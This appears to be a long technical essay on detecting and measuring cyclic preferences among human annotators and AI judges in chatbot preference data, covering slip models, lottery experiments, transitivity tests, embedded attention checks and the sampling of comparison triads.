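The last check matters because repeating a question cannot show whether annotators interpret it the same way. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" may give the same answer every time and still be judging by a different criterion from everyone else.

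To test stability over time, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100, for cases where someone had scored an identical reply more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases there was no plausible basis for a preference, and that in another 14 the annotator had probably constructed one on the spot. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not measure how often people agree with themselves. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could reasonably care about.

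The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings still differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

In one study, filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. If inconsistency were just random noise, removing the inconsistent annotators should not push the ratings in one direction.

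However, this filter measured consistency without repeated questions, by comparing how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. Requests on one theme can differ a great deal in how harmful they are, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones may look inconsistent. Keeping only the less consistent half of annotators also changed some verdicts. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority flipped on 17 prompts with the more consistent half and on 11 with the less consistent half. The choice of annotators can therefore change a dataset's verdicts, but this result does not show how many of those verdicts were due to slips.

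Most of this evidence consists of ratings, which cannot be converted into a slip rate for comparisons. Suppose an annotator scores answer A at 87 and answer B at 40 on Monday, then 54 and 30 on Friday. Her rating of A has fallen by 33 points, which Ghafouri and colleagues would count as a clear inconsistency, but she prefers A both times. If she scores them at 62 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 62 on Friday, each rating has changed by only two points, but her preference has reversed.

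## When a cycle counts as a real preference

An annotator has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer who sees these answers could make any of three claims about them, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. These three answers form a cycle. The record itself shows this.
2. This group of annotators produces more cycles than slips explain. To show this, the developer needs many closed triads and a noise benchmark from repeated questions.
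3. This annotator really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To show this, the developer needs her repeated answers to all three questions.

A developer can show that some annotators in a group have cyclic preferences without knowing which ones. If annotators slip on 20% of comparisons and 5% of them have a cyclic preference on a typical triad, the cycle rate is 17.8%, compared with 16% if nobody has one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 3,300 closed triads, even if the 16% baseline is known exactly. The excess would be the same whether a few people always had cyclic preferences or everybody had them occasionally.

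### What one person's answers can show

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 annotators who judge the same triad, 500 have a cyclic preference and 9,500 have a ranking. Each answer has an independent 20% chance of contradicting the annotator's actual preference.

Annotators with a cyclic preference record a cycle if they make no slips (0.8³, or 51.2%) or if they slip on all three pairs, which reverses the cycle (0.2³, or 0.8%). Together that is 52% of them, or 260 people. By the formula for slips given earlier, 16% of annotators with a ranking also record a cycle, which is 1,520 people. So 260 of the 1,780 recorded cycles, or about 15%, come from annotators with a cyclic preference.

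Now everyone judges the triad again. The chance of the same cycle both times is:

- 0.512² + 0.008² = 26.2% for someone with a cyclic preference, or 131 people;
- 0.128² + 0.032² = 1.7% for someone with a ranking, or 165 people. Here 12.8% is the chance of the cycle that takes one slip, and 3.2% is the chance of the reverse cycle, which takes two.

| Same cycle in every round | Answers per person | People with a cyclic preference | People with a ranking | Share who really have a cyclic preference |
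|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 3 | 260 | 1,520 | 15% |
| 2 rounds | 6 | 131 | 165 | 44% |
| 3 rounds | 9 | 67 | 20 | 77% |

Even if the second round repeats the same cycle, so that all six answers agree, the annotator is still slightly more likely than not to have a ranking. With any other result in the second round, the probability of a cyclic preference falls to 9%.

A cycle is much stronger evidence of a real cyclic preference when annotators slip less often. At a slip rate of 10%, the probability that the preference is real is 30% after one cycle and 81% after the same cycle appears twice. A cycle is weaker evidence when cyclic preferences are rarer. If only 1% of annotators have one, the probabilities at a 20% slip rate are 3% and 13%.

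Requiring people to produce the same cycle twice also misses 74% of those with a cyclic preference, the people the developer is looking for. Using the majority over five rounds would catch 84% of them and be right about as often (45% of the time). But it takes 15 answers per person, and someone who moves between rankings, like the adviser who always chose the nearest meeting place, can also produce a majority cycle.

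Unequal slip rates can also make a consistent ranking look like a real cycle. Suppose an annotator ranks A over B over C, never slips on the two neighbouring pairs, and has to guess between A and C. They will give the same cycle twice 25% of the time, almost as often as an annotator whose preferences really are cyclic.

The true and error model that Birnbaum uses deals with this by estimating a separate slip rate for each pair. Two rounds of three choices have 64 possible outcomes. The model predicts how often each occurs from the three slip rates and the shares of eight possible preference patterns (six rankings and two cycles). Guessing between A and C produces frequent reversals on that pair and few on the others. The researcher then fits the model again without the two cyclic patterns. If the fit gets much worse, rankings and slips alone cannot explain the answers.

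### The argument over Tversky's experiment

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people pass such tests, mostly based on choices between lotteries. Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles in which a higher prize came with a lower chance of winning. Eight students chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, and Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, several students' preferences formed systematic cycles, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

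Regenwetter and colleagues object that these students may have switched between rankings without ever having a cyclic preference. They add that Tversky had picked the eight who seemed prone to cycles from 18 volunteers. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality instead, six of the eight students violated it, but only one by a statistically significant margin. Of 107 datasets that pooled answers from many people, 12 violated it, four of them significantly, and chance alone would produce about that many significant violations.

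They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. The students chose among five lotteries in each of three sets, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as sandwiches, film rentals and paperbacks. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality, in both cash sets.

The published counts from this experiment also give cycle rates for individual people, which are missing for chatbot answers. Each student completed 200 closed triads per set. On average, about 11% of these were cycles in each of the cash sets, and just under 3% in the set with other prizes. The highest individual rate was 27.5%, slightly above the rate for coin flips, but that student's percentages did not significantly violate the triangle inequality. The student with the significant violations had rates of 14.5% and 23%. A high cycle rate can therefore come from someone who is close to indifferent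 or keeps changing rankings.

People with cyclic preferences can also satisfy the triangle inequality, as the earlier examples showed, which weakens this defence of transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues report that their test rejected 77% of 1,000 simulated alternatives, but all the simulated percentages violated the inequality, so that figure does not cover people with cyclic preferences who satisfy it.

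Other researchers still interpret the lottery data as Tversky did. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of his task and find that many people violate weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. They argue that this happens because people compare lotteries one feature at a time. Their evidence is open to the same objection as Tversky's.

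### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for lotteries that would make cycles common. One of their sets contains these three:

- X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
- Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Anyone who always picks the option more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

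One hundred students answered the questions for 11 such sets twice, with a ranking task in between. For the set above, 59% gave a cycle in the first round, and about as many did in the second. The rates for the other sets ranged from 4% to 35%.

Butler and Pogrebna argue that slips cannot produce a cycle rate above 25%, and that random switching between rankings cannot produce one above 8/27, or 29.6%. Both ceilings are too low. Slips can make half of all triads cycles if people guess on one pair and never slip on the other two. The 8/27 figure is the chance of a cycle in one direction when someone draws one of three rankings afresh for each question. The reverse cycle adds 1/27, which raises the ceiling to a third. The observed 59% also exceeds the corrected ceilings, although a true rate of 50% would produce at least 59 cycles among 100 people about 4% of the time.

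The repeated answers provide better evidence, and they do not support the theory behind the lotteries. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets. All three cycles ran opposite to the predicted direction, with Y over X, X over Z and Z over Y. Averaged over all the sets, an estimated 18% of people had this cyclic preference.

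The estimate for the set above was 51%, with a range of 40% to 62%, but the true and error model fits this set worst. Of the 59 students who gave a cycle in the first round, 26 repeated it in the second and eight gave the exact opposite cycle. It is hard to describe those eight as having any stable preference.

### Sixty answers to each question

Each person completed only two rounds, so these data could not show whether a few students always had cyclic preferences or many had them now and then. To find out, Birnbaum used four of the sets in the 60-answer experiment described earlier. That experiment's 30 short sessions took place within two hours. Of the 24 students who took part, he left out two whose answers were close to random.

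For 20 of the remaining 22, the most common pattern was a ranking. Seven showed statistically significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. One of these had a cyclic preference an estimated 95% of the time, and another only 8%. Cycles made up about 14% of all estimated preference patterns.

One of the seven students shows how a test based on percentages can miss a cyclic preference. This student gave a mixture of patterns for about 21 sessions, then gave the same cycle in all four sets in each of the last eight sessions. Yet the student's percentages over the whole experiment satisfied the triangle inequality in every set. In the first set, for example, the student chose X over Y 45% of the time, Y over Z every time and Z over X 33% of the time, which looks like a ranking with Y at the top. Two others of the seven also had percentages that satisfied the inequality.

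The main doubt about this study is that the experiment itself may have created the preferences. Nearly every question offered a safer lottery and a riskier one that paid slightly more on average, and after several hundred of these a person may settle on a rule for answering. Five students usually chose the safer lottery even when the other paid at least as much on every possible draw. Birnbaum accepts that the design may also have produced some of the cycles. The same could happen to annotators who judge hundreds of pairs of chatbot answers in a row.

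The rates also depended heavily on the procedure. The cycle that accounted for an estimated 51% of preferences in the £15 set accounted for only 2% here. The numbers were the same, but the prizes were in dollars, the students came from another country, and a single draw decided both lotteries. If cycle rates can change this much between two versions of the same question, a rate for lotteries is a poor guide to the rate for chatbot answers.

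### Using response times to rule out noise

People tend to take longer over a choice when they like the options almost equally, and these are also the choices on which they are most likely to slip. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use this to separate preferences from noise. They conclude that a person prefers A to B only if, for every time limit t,

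P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t)

Here P(A) is how often the person chooses A over B, and F_A(t) is the share of those choices made within t seconds. The condition requires at least as many choices for A as for B within every time limit t. If B leads among the quick answers and A overtakes it only when slower ones are included, the condition fails even though A has the overall majority.

This condition also addresses the objection about switching between rankings. If it holds, the paper's assumptions imply that A has the higher average strength of preference. Someone who switches between several sets of scores still has an average score for each option, and these averages cannot form a cycle.

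The paper applies the method to two existing lottery experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. In the first experiment, the method could establish every preference in 21% of the closed loops of lotteries, and an average of 19% of those loops per person were intransitive. In the second, the figures were 54% and 14%. The 19% and 14% are not cycle rates in the sense used so far, because some loops contain more than three lotteries.

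However, the proof concerns a person's long-run choice frequencies and response times, while the data contain a limited number of answers. In one of the paper's examples of a genuine cycle, the participant answered 20 times per pair and chose the three winning lotteries 65%, 90% and 60% of the time. The 60% is 12 answers out of 20, and a participant choosing at random would have about a one in four chance of picking the lottery that completes the cycle at least 12 times. There could therefore be fewer genuine cycles than the paper suggests, even if its assumptions about response times are right.

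### Testing for transitivity

Most of these tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. If they find none, the person's preferences may be transitive, or there may be too little data. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 55% of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. With 20 answers per pair, the observed majorities will form this cycle only 21% of the time, and the violation will be statistically significant even less often.

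Observing few cycles does not prove that someone has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by a partly random procedure can still be transitive most of the time.

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the burden of proof by making a violation of weak stochastic transitivity the null hypothesis. The test accepts transitivity only if the data are clearly incompatible with a violation. It measures how far the percentages in each triad are from the nearest violation and bases the result on the triad closest to one.

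Take three responses, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and A ahead of C by the same percentage p. The nearest violation is a tie between A and C, and with n answers per pair the distance from it is

2n × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The distance must exceed 4.23 to keep the risk of wrongly accepting transitivity at about 5%. With 100 answers per pair and p at 60%, the distance is 4.03, so 300 answers are not quite enough, even though the majorities on all three pairs fit the same ranking. At 61%, the distance is 4.88, which is enough. Three answers per pair are never enough, because the distance is at most 4.16 even if they all agree.

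Toyoda ran simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items, 100 to 900 answers per pair, and the better item winning 55%, 60% or 65% of the time. The false acceptance rate stayed near or below 5%, and the test detected transitivity more often as the number of answers or the winning margin increased. This design requires 300 to 2,700 answers in total for three items and 10,500 to 94,500 for 15. The test needs the same number of answers for every pair, and Toyoda leaves sparse data to future work.

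Even a positive result is about percentages, not what a person prefers at a given moment. The student whose choices were cyclic in the last eight sessions of Birnbaum's experiment still satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in three of the four sets.

### Why lottery experiments are hard to repeat with long answers

In the two experiments with response times, people took an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds per choice. Reading two 300-word chatbot answers takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, so one annotator would need seven and a half hours to judge each of the three pairs in a triad 60 times. Toyoda's smallest design would take twelve and a half hours.

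Memory is a bigger obstacle than cost. Regenwetter and colleagues mixed their lotteries with many similar ones to make it hard for participants to recognise a pair they had already judged. An annotator who has read three explanations of ibuprofen and kidney function will probably recognise them the next time, and may repeat her earlier choice without comparing them again. Her answers would then agree perfectly but add almost no evidence. In the example with 10,000 annotators, if everyone repeated their first answers, the probability would stay at 15% however many rounds they completed.

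Response times are also harder to interpret, because annotators spend most of the time reading. An annotator may decide slowly because the answers are equally good, or because one of them is long and has its main point in the last paragraph.

Another advantage of lotteries is that researchers can change the numbers and see whether the same rule produces a cycle in a new set. Nobody can adjust how accurate or reassuring a text is with the same precision.

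The two-round version of the true and error model is the most practical of these methods for long answers. Each annotator judges each pair in a triad twice, which takes about 15 minutes of reading, and the model estimates what share of the group has a cyclic preference. This estimate can support a claim about the group, but six answers are usually too few to tell whether an individual annotator's preference is cyclic.

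### Several orderings in one AI judge

An AI judge can make each comparison with no memory of its earlier answers, so a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times. Chawla and colleagues did this with 50 items per task, using four wordings and both presentation orders for every pair. To test their explanation, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the models' choices on those pairs from their choices on the rest.

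On these hidden pairs, a mixture of orderings outperformed a single ordering by the widest margin for moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives. It did little or no better for city populations and jokes.

The orderings seem to mean different things in different tasks. In the moral dilemmas, the models chose which person a runaway car should hit. One ordering mainly protected children and pregnant women, and another, found in the human data, protected doctors and executives. In tasks with a correct answer, having several orderings suggests confusion. When ranking 50 American cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver was also in an unusually large share of the inconsistent triads.

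These results do not show how many of the models' cycles come from switching, because Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity, which can fail without a cycle. For example, it fails if A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, even though A is clearly first and C last. The number of orderings is also uncertain, because the method worked well on simulated data with up to four orderings but less well with five. The highest estimates, at almost five, are therefore the least reliable. There is also no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

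A developer could test the explanation by naming one criterion in the instructions, for instance by asking only which answer about ibuprofen is more accurate. If a judge's cycles come from switching between accuracy and reassurance, most should disappear. Cycles that persist under a single criterion, in both presentation orders, would be better evidence of a cyclic preference.

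## Closed triads and checks placed inside ordinary annotation

A developer can collect closed triads without a separate experiment by mixing them into the comparisons that annotators already make. Researchers who study search engines have long asked one person to judge every pair of results for a query. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, by Hui and Berberich, cites an earlier study of this kind in which 99% of triples from six trained judges were transitive, a cycle rate of about 1%. Those judges only had to decide which document was more relevant, so people choosing the better chatbot answer overall may well produce more cycles.

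### Collecting a closed triad

Closed triads rarely turn up by chance when many people share the work. Hui and Berberich had about 50 crowd workers compare 792 pairs of documents without ties, and each worker judged 55 pairs on average. If the pairs had gone to workers at random, one person would have judged all three pairs in only about 44 of the 2,640 triads. A developer who wants individual cycle rates therefore has to reserve all three pairs for the same person:

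1. Pick a prompt at random from those waiting for annotation.
2. Generate three responses in the same way as the other responses in the dataset.
3. Assign the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C to one annotator as separate questions, with the usual instructions.
4. Put the three questions in random order and scatter them among the annotator's other work.
5. For each question, choose at random which response appears on the left.
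6. Record the answer, the annotator, the session, the time and which response was on the left.

If each gap between a triad's comparisons contains 20 others, the minimum that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for repeated questions, the triad spans 43 comparisons. For 300-word answers, that is almost two hours of reading. The comparisons in the gaps can be ordinary work or belong to other triads, so spacing out the triad adds no work. Some annotators will still notice the repeated prompt.

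Hui and Berberich had workers click a button before answering, to separate reading time from deciding time. The median time after the click was 1.4 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the whole question, so most workers had probably made up their minds while reading. The total time can still help identify answers given too quickly for anyone to have read both responses.

### Why the three responses should not appear together

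Showing all three responses on one screen would save time because the annotator would read each only once, but it could change her choices. When answers B and C to the ibuprofen question appear alone, she picks B because it is much clearer. If A is next to them, she can see from its explanation of the kidney risk what B leaves out, and she may pick C instead. Her choices would then form the ranking C, A, B instead of a cycle.

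*DeepHalo* (2026) describes this as a context effect, in which the other options change how attractive an option seems. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* measured such effects in two AI judges, which ranked responses A, B and C and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases. Some of these may have been close pairs that any small change to the prompt would have reversed.

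*Two for the price of one* (2022) randomly assigned human survey respondents to rank the options, to pick the best and the worst, or to pick the best and then the next best. The estimated preferences differed between the three methods.

An annotator who sees all three responses on one screen may also rank them first and answer from that ranking, which rules out cycles. Asking about each pair separately reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them, because an annotator who has already read A may remember the kidney risk when she compares B and C. Randomizing the question order at least stops this from always affecting the same pair.

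### Adding a third response to an existing dataset

A developer who already has preference data can close a triad with two new comparisons instead of three:

1. Take a pair, A and B, that an annotator has already judged.
2. Generate a third response, C, to the same prompt.
3. Send B–C and A–C to the same annotator.

This requires individual answers with annotator identifiers, and annotators the developer can still reach. Those who return may not be typical. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only ten of the 87 participants took part in the repeat session. The old pairs may not be typical either. There, the researchers had an AI model screen 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which the user's personal information made the most difference. Triads built on such pairs could have a different cycle rate from triads built on random pairs.

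The third response, C, should be about as good as the other two, A and B. If C comes from a newer chatbot and beats each of them 95% of the time, independent choices at these rates form a cycle in only 4.75% of triads (0.95 × 0.05), however closely A and B are matched. If C is evenly matched with both, the figure is 25%.

The delay between the old answer and the new ones can create cycles too. Suppose an annotator makes no mistakes and always has a consistent ranking, but has changed her mind about A and B in 10% of triads since she first judged them. In those triads, her old answer forms a cycle with the new ones only if she now ranks C between A and B, which is the case in about a third of rankings. About 3.3% of all her triads would therefore be cycles, although she never had a cyclic preference. If her old answers were unrelated to her present preferences, 16.7% would be cycles. A change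 of mind can also hide a cycle that would have appeared if she had made all three comparisons on the same day.

One advantage of a long delay is that the annotator is less likely to remember her old choice and adjust her new ones to fit it.

To measure the effect of the delay, the developer can ask about A and B again in a random fifth of the triads, alongside the two new pairs. Each of these triads then has one version with the old answer and one with the new. If 12% are cycles with the old answers and 8% with the new ones, the delay has added about four percentage points to the cycle rate.

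### Asking the third question only after a chain

The developer can ask about A–B and B–C first, and about A–C only when those two answers form a chain, since no other pair of answers can lead to a cycle. (Amidei's money-saving proposal does the opposite and skips the third question after a chain.) If the labels are random and the cycle rate is c, the average number of questions per triad is

2 + c + (1 − c)/3

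At a cycle rate of 8%, this takes an average of 2.39 questions instead of 3, or 20% fewer. When the first answer already exists, as in an old dataset, closing a triad takes an average of 1.39 new questions instead of 2, or about 30% fewer.

Triads that stop after two answers count as transitive, so they belong in the denominator. If the developer left them out, the rate would rise from 8% to a chain-based 20.7%.

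The developer can ask even fewer questions by using a reward model to predict which of the three responses is likely to be the best or the worst, and comparing that response with the other two first. If the prediction were always right, only cycles would produce a chain, and the average would fall to 2.08 questions. Choosing the shared response this way wouldn't bias the count of cycles, because every response in a cycle wins once and loses once, so the first two questions produce a chain whichever response they share.

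The main drawback is the loss of training data. At a cycle rate of 8%, 61% of triads lack a third answer, and these are the answers a developer would most want. After a chain, the third answer is fairly predictable, since it agrees with the first two 79% of the time. If B beat both A and C, the rule skips the comparison between A and C, even though the developer knows nothing about which of them is better.

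Slips also become harder to measure. The third questions that remain mostly compare an annotator's first choice with her last. These comparisons are easier than average, so repeating them would underestimate how often she slips. The true and error model also needs all three answers in both rounds. Asking all three questions in a random subset of triads would solve both problems.

The annotation software also has to choose questions while the annotator is working, whereas complete triads only need a list prepared in advance.

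### Side bias as a source of cycles

If an annotator always picks the response on the left, whether a triad forms a cycle depends on how the pairs are laid out. Two of the eight possible layouts produce a cycle, namely (A,B), (B,C), (C,A) and its mirror image, so randomising the sides gives a cycle rate of 25%.

Few annotators are this extreme. A more realistic annotator might pick the left response regardless of content in a share b of pairs, and otherwise follow a ranking without slips. Averaged over the six possible rankings, her cycle rates are:

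| Layout | Formula | b = 5% | b = 20% | b = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B), (B,C), (C,A) | (b + b²)/2 | 2.6% | 12% | 100% |
| (A,B), (B,C), (A,C) | b(1 − b)/2 | 2.4% | 8% | 0% |
| Random sides | (b/2)(1 − b/2) | 2.4% | 9% | 25% |

Under the second layout, an annotator who always picks the left response produces no cycles, but one with a moderate side bias still does. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the rates at which annotators preferred the two positions differed by 5.1%. Some of that difference may exist because stronger models wrote more of the responses in second position. If all of it were side bias, it would produce a cycle rate of about 2.5% under any of these layouts.

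The layout matters more for AI judges with a strong position bias. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their transitivity test with the pairs listed as A and B, B and C, and C and A. If the judges saw the responses in that order, position bias may have raised the reported rates.

If the data record which side each item appeared on, a simple test for this problem is to compare the cycle rate in triads with a circular layout, such as (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A), with the rate in other triads. When sides are random, a quarter of triads have a circular layout. For the annotator with a 20% bias, the cycle rate is 12% in these triads and 8% in the others. Chawla and colleagues used a similar control to rule out order effects in AI models, by repeating their transitivity tests separately for each combination of wording and presentation order.

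### What embedded checks can detect

Developers often hide test questions among ordinary comparisons. Four kinds are useful in a study of cycles:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question with an obvious winner | Random answers and failure to read | Slips and cycles in close comparisons |
| Pair repeated with the sides swapped | Side bias and slips | Stable cyclic preferences |
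| Triad with a planted clear order | Slips, including those that give a wrong ranking | Slips on closer pairs |
| Triad with conflicting criteria | Whether the procedure can record cycles | How common cycles are in ordinary data |

Questions with an obvious winner are the usual attention check. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these checks need answers that are certain and the same format as the other questions. They selected the questions with a reward model, taking the pairs where its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs with the most certain predictions, the model agreed with the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tested.

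They then tried these obvious-winner questions on 90 annotators, alongside instructions such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of check, they compared annotators who passed every check with those who failed at least one, using accuracy on the remaining questions. The accuracy gap was larger for the obvious-winner questions, which were harder to recognise as tests.

Passing such a check is weak evidence that an annotator's choices are free of cycles. A reward model's confidence is highest when one response is better in nearly every way, while cycles like the one in the ibuprofen example arise when different qualities favour different responses. The annotator in that example would easily judge a pair in which one answer was more accurate, clearer and more reassuring. An annotator who reads carefully but guesses between closely matched responses would also pass, even though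 25% of her closely matched triads would be cycles. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading either one might fail, but would never produce a cycle.

The pass mark also matters. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) put 20 obvious questions into each online session and excluded participants who got more than 20% of them wrong, which happened in 7 of 60 sessions. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would pass only 0.6% of the time, but someone who answered 20% of all questions wrongly by accident would pass 63% of the time, and those errors would turn 16% of their triads into cycles.

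Checks also need to come from the same sessions as the triads, because annotators may be more careful at the start. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), attention tests made up 9.4% of training tasks, and each group of 500 annotators had to pass at least 85% of them before starting the main phase. In that phase, the researchers asked for a written reason for 28% of the annotations. Such reasons might explain cycles better than attention tests, since they could show that an annotator judged one pair on accuracy and the next on tone.

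*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual chatbot answers, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the sides swapped, and people's choices were more than 90% consistent on average. If the same person judged both copies, this implies a noise benchmark below about 5%, compared with 16% from the memory study. Someone with a stable cyclic preference would pass all of these checks because they would give the same three answers each time.

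*Pairwise or Pointwise?* shows how to build triads with a planted order. Each of its prompts contains a question and three formatting instructions, such as explaining how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and some bullet points. One response follows all three instructions, and other versions break one, two or all three. Software can check which instructions each version follows, so the correct order is known if annotators judge by instruction-following. For a task about overall quality, removing important facts step by step would make more sense. The versions should have the same tone, because AI judges made more mistakes when the researchers made the worse response sound more assertive.

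Planted triads reveal more slips than ordinary ones because the developer knows the right order. At a slip rate of 10%, 9% of triads are cycles and another 18% end up in a wrong ranking. The developer can count both in planted triads, but only the cycles in ordinary ones, where a wrong ranking looks like any other preference.

Triads with conflicting criteria test whether the procedure would record cyclic preferences if annotators had them. The cyclic datasets in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* are a good starting point. A developer could search the same AI-generated ratings for three responses with a pattern like the one in the ibuprofen table, and have a person check that the differences are noticeable.

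If annotators produce no more cycles on these triads than on the planted ones, the procedure may be missing cycles, or annotators may be weighing all the qualities together. *Risky decision making* (2016) gives a reason to expect the second explanation. Several experiments with lotteries did not find the cycles that theories such as regret theory predict, even where the theories implied that cycles must occur. The paper adds that people might still violate transitivity in some other way. The developer should therefore treat these triads as a test of the procedure, and exclude both these and the planted triads from the main cycle rate.

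### Removing annotators who produce cycles

Some developers may want to drop annotators who produce many cycles, which can work well for training data. Suppose everyone has transitive preferences, but 80% of annotators slip on 5% of questions and the other 20% slip on 30%. Their cycle rates are 4.75% and 21%, which average out at 8%. If each annotator judges ten closed triads and the developer removes everyone with two or more cycles, 65% of the careless annotators are removed and only 8% of the careful ones.

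The same filter makes the measured cycle rate too low. Among the remaining annotators, the rate on those ten triads is 3.7%, lower than the rate for careful annotators alone, because the filter also removed careful annotators whose mistakes happened to produce cycles. If the remaining annotators judged ten new triads each, their cycle rate would be 6.1%.

An annotator who slips on only 5% of questions but has a cyclic preference on a fifth of triads also has a cycle rate of 21%, so the filter is just as likely to remove her as a careless annotator. Repeating pairs would distinguish them, because her two answers to the same pair would differ 9.5% of the time, compared with 42% for the careless annotator.

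Health economists have argued about this kind of filtering for years. They often ask survey respondents to choose between hypothetical options, such as treatments with different benefits and side effects, and some researchers delete answers that look irrational. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, warn that this may remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power.

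People who fail such tests often have a reason. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle asked respondents to think aloud and found that the tests labelled some people irrational who gave sensible explanations. They had often inferred something about an option that the survey did not mention. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, by MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, reports that 34 of 201 respondents failed a check. When the researchers asked those 34 about their choices, around 40% gave reasons other than ignoring part of the information or using a shortcut. The paper recommends investigating failures further.

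Surveys differ in how they treat respondents who fail these checks. *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults* excluded 19.8% of its sample for choosing a clearly worse option. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* kept everyone, though 91% of respondents passed an obvious-winner test and 77% gave the same answer to a repeated question. Excluding those who failed the obvious-winner test made no difference to its estimates. Few such surveys test for cycles. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, by Johnson, Yang and Reed, found a transitivity test in only three of the datasets it reviewed, and nobody failed it.

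Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, consider both obvious-winner and repeated questions unreliable for screening people. They recommend a test based on how well a statistical model predicts each person's answers. That test would suit a study of cycles poorly if the model gave each response a single score, because it could not distinguish a sincere cycle from random answers.

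Excluding annotators can change results even when the filter doesn't target cycles. In an image experiment for *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), annotators estimated how likely they were to prefer one option to another. The researchers excluded anyone whose probabilities for the two opposite choices added to more than 1.1, which left 29 of 60 annotators. The remaining annotators had stronger preferences, so the measured effects were larger.

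Developers who clean existing datasets face the same choice with individual labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its full curation process, including the cleaning described earlier, reached 84% agreement with human judgement on subjective pairs, compared with 76% for human annotation alone. The paper suggests that developers could also use the cleaned data to train models that represent cycles, but the cleaning would already have removed much of what those models are supposed to learn. Liu and colleagues, whose *Voting with the Graph* also filters cycles out of AI judgements, acknowledge that their method assumes most cycles are random errors and may discard valid preferences if that assumption is wrong. They suggest looking for cyclic patterns that recur across samples.

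It makes sense to measure the cycle rate before filtering the training data. If a developer has to exclude careless annotators from the measurement, they should set an exclusion rule based on obvious-winner questions and swapped pairs before looking at any cycles. Publishing the cycle rate with and without the excluded annotators would show how much the rule affects it.

Annotators should not lose pay or work because of their cycles. If they did, their safest strategy would be to always pick the longer response, which would produce no cycles but labels that record only length.

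## Which triads to ask for and what they cost

Developers need a random sample of triads to estimate how common cycles are. If they instead want examples of cycles, perhaps to train a model that can represent them, they will find more among closely matched responses and among responses that are each better at something different. The raw cycle rate in this targeted sample will be higher than the rate in the whole dataset, but developers can correct it if they know each triad's probability of being selected.

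### Estimating a rate and finding cycles

Suppose there are 10,000 candidate triads, and the developer can pay annotators to judge 1,000. A reward model flags 2,000 of the candidates because their three responses have similar scores. The developer doesn't know it, but 24% of the flagged triads would turn out to be cycles, compared with 4% of the others and 8% overall.

If the developer takes 500 triads from each group, they can expect 120 cycles among the flagged triads and 20 among the others, a raw rate of 14%. But each flagged triad in the sample stands for four candidates (2,000/500), and each of the others stands for 16 (8,000/500). Weighting them accordingly gives 120 × 4 + 20 × 16 = 800 cycles among 10,000 candidates, or 8%. In general, if p is a triad's chance of selection,

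cycle rate = (sum of 1/p over the cycles) / (sum of 1/p over all sampled triads)

| Flagged triads | Other triads | Expected cycles | Raw rate | 95% margin after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 80 | 8% | ±1.6 points |
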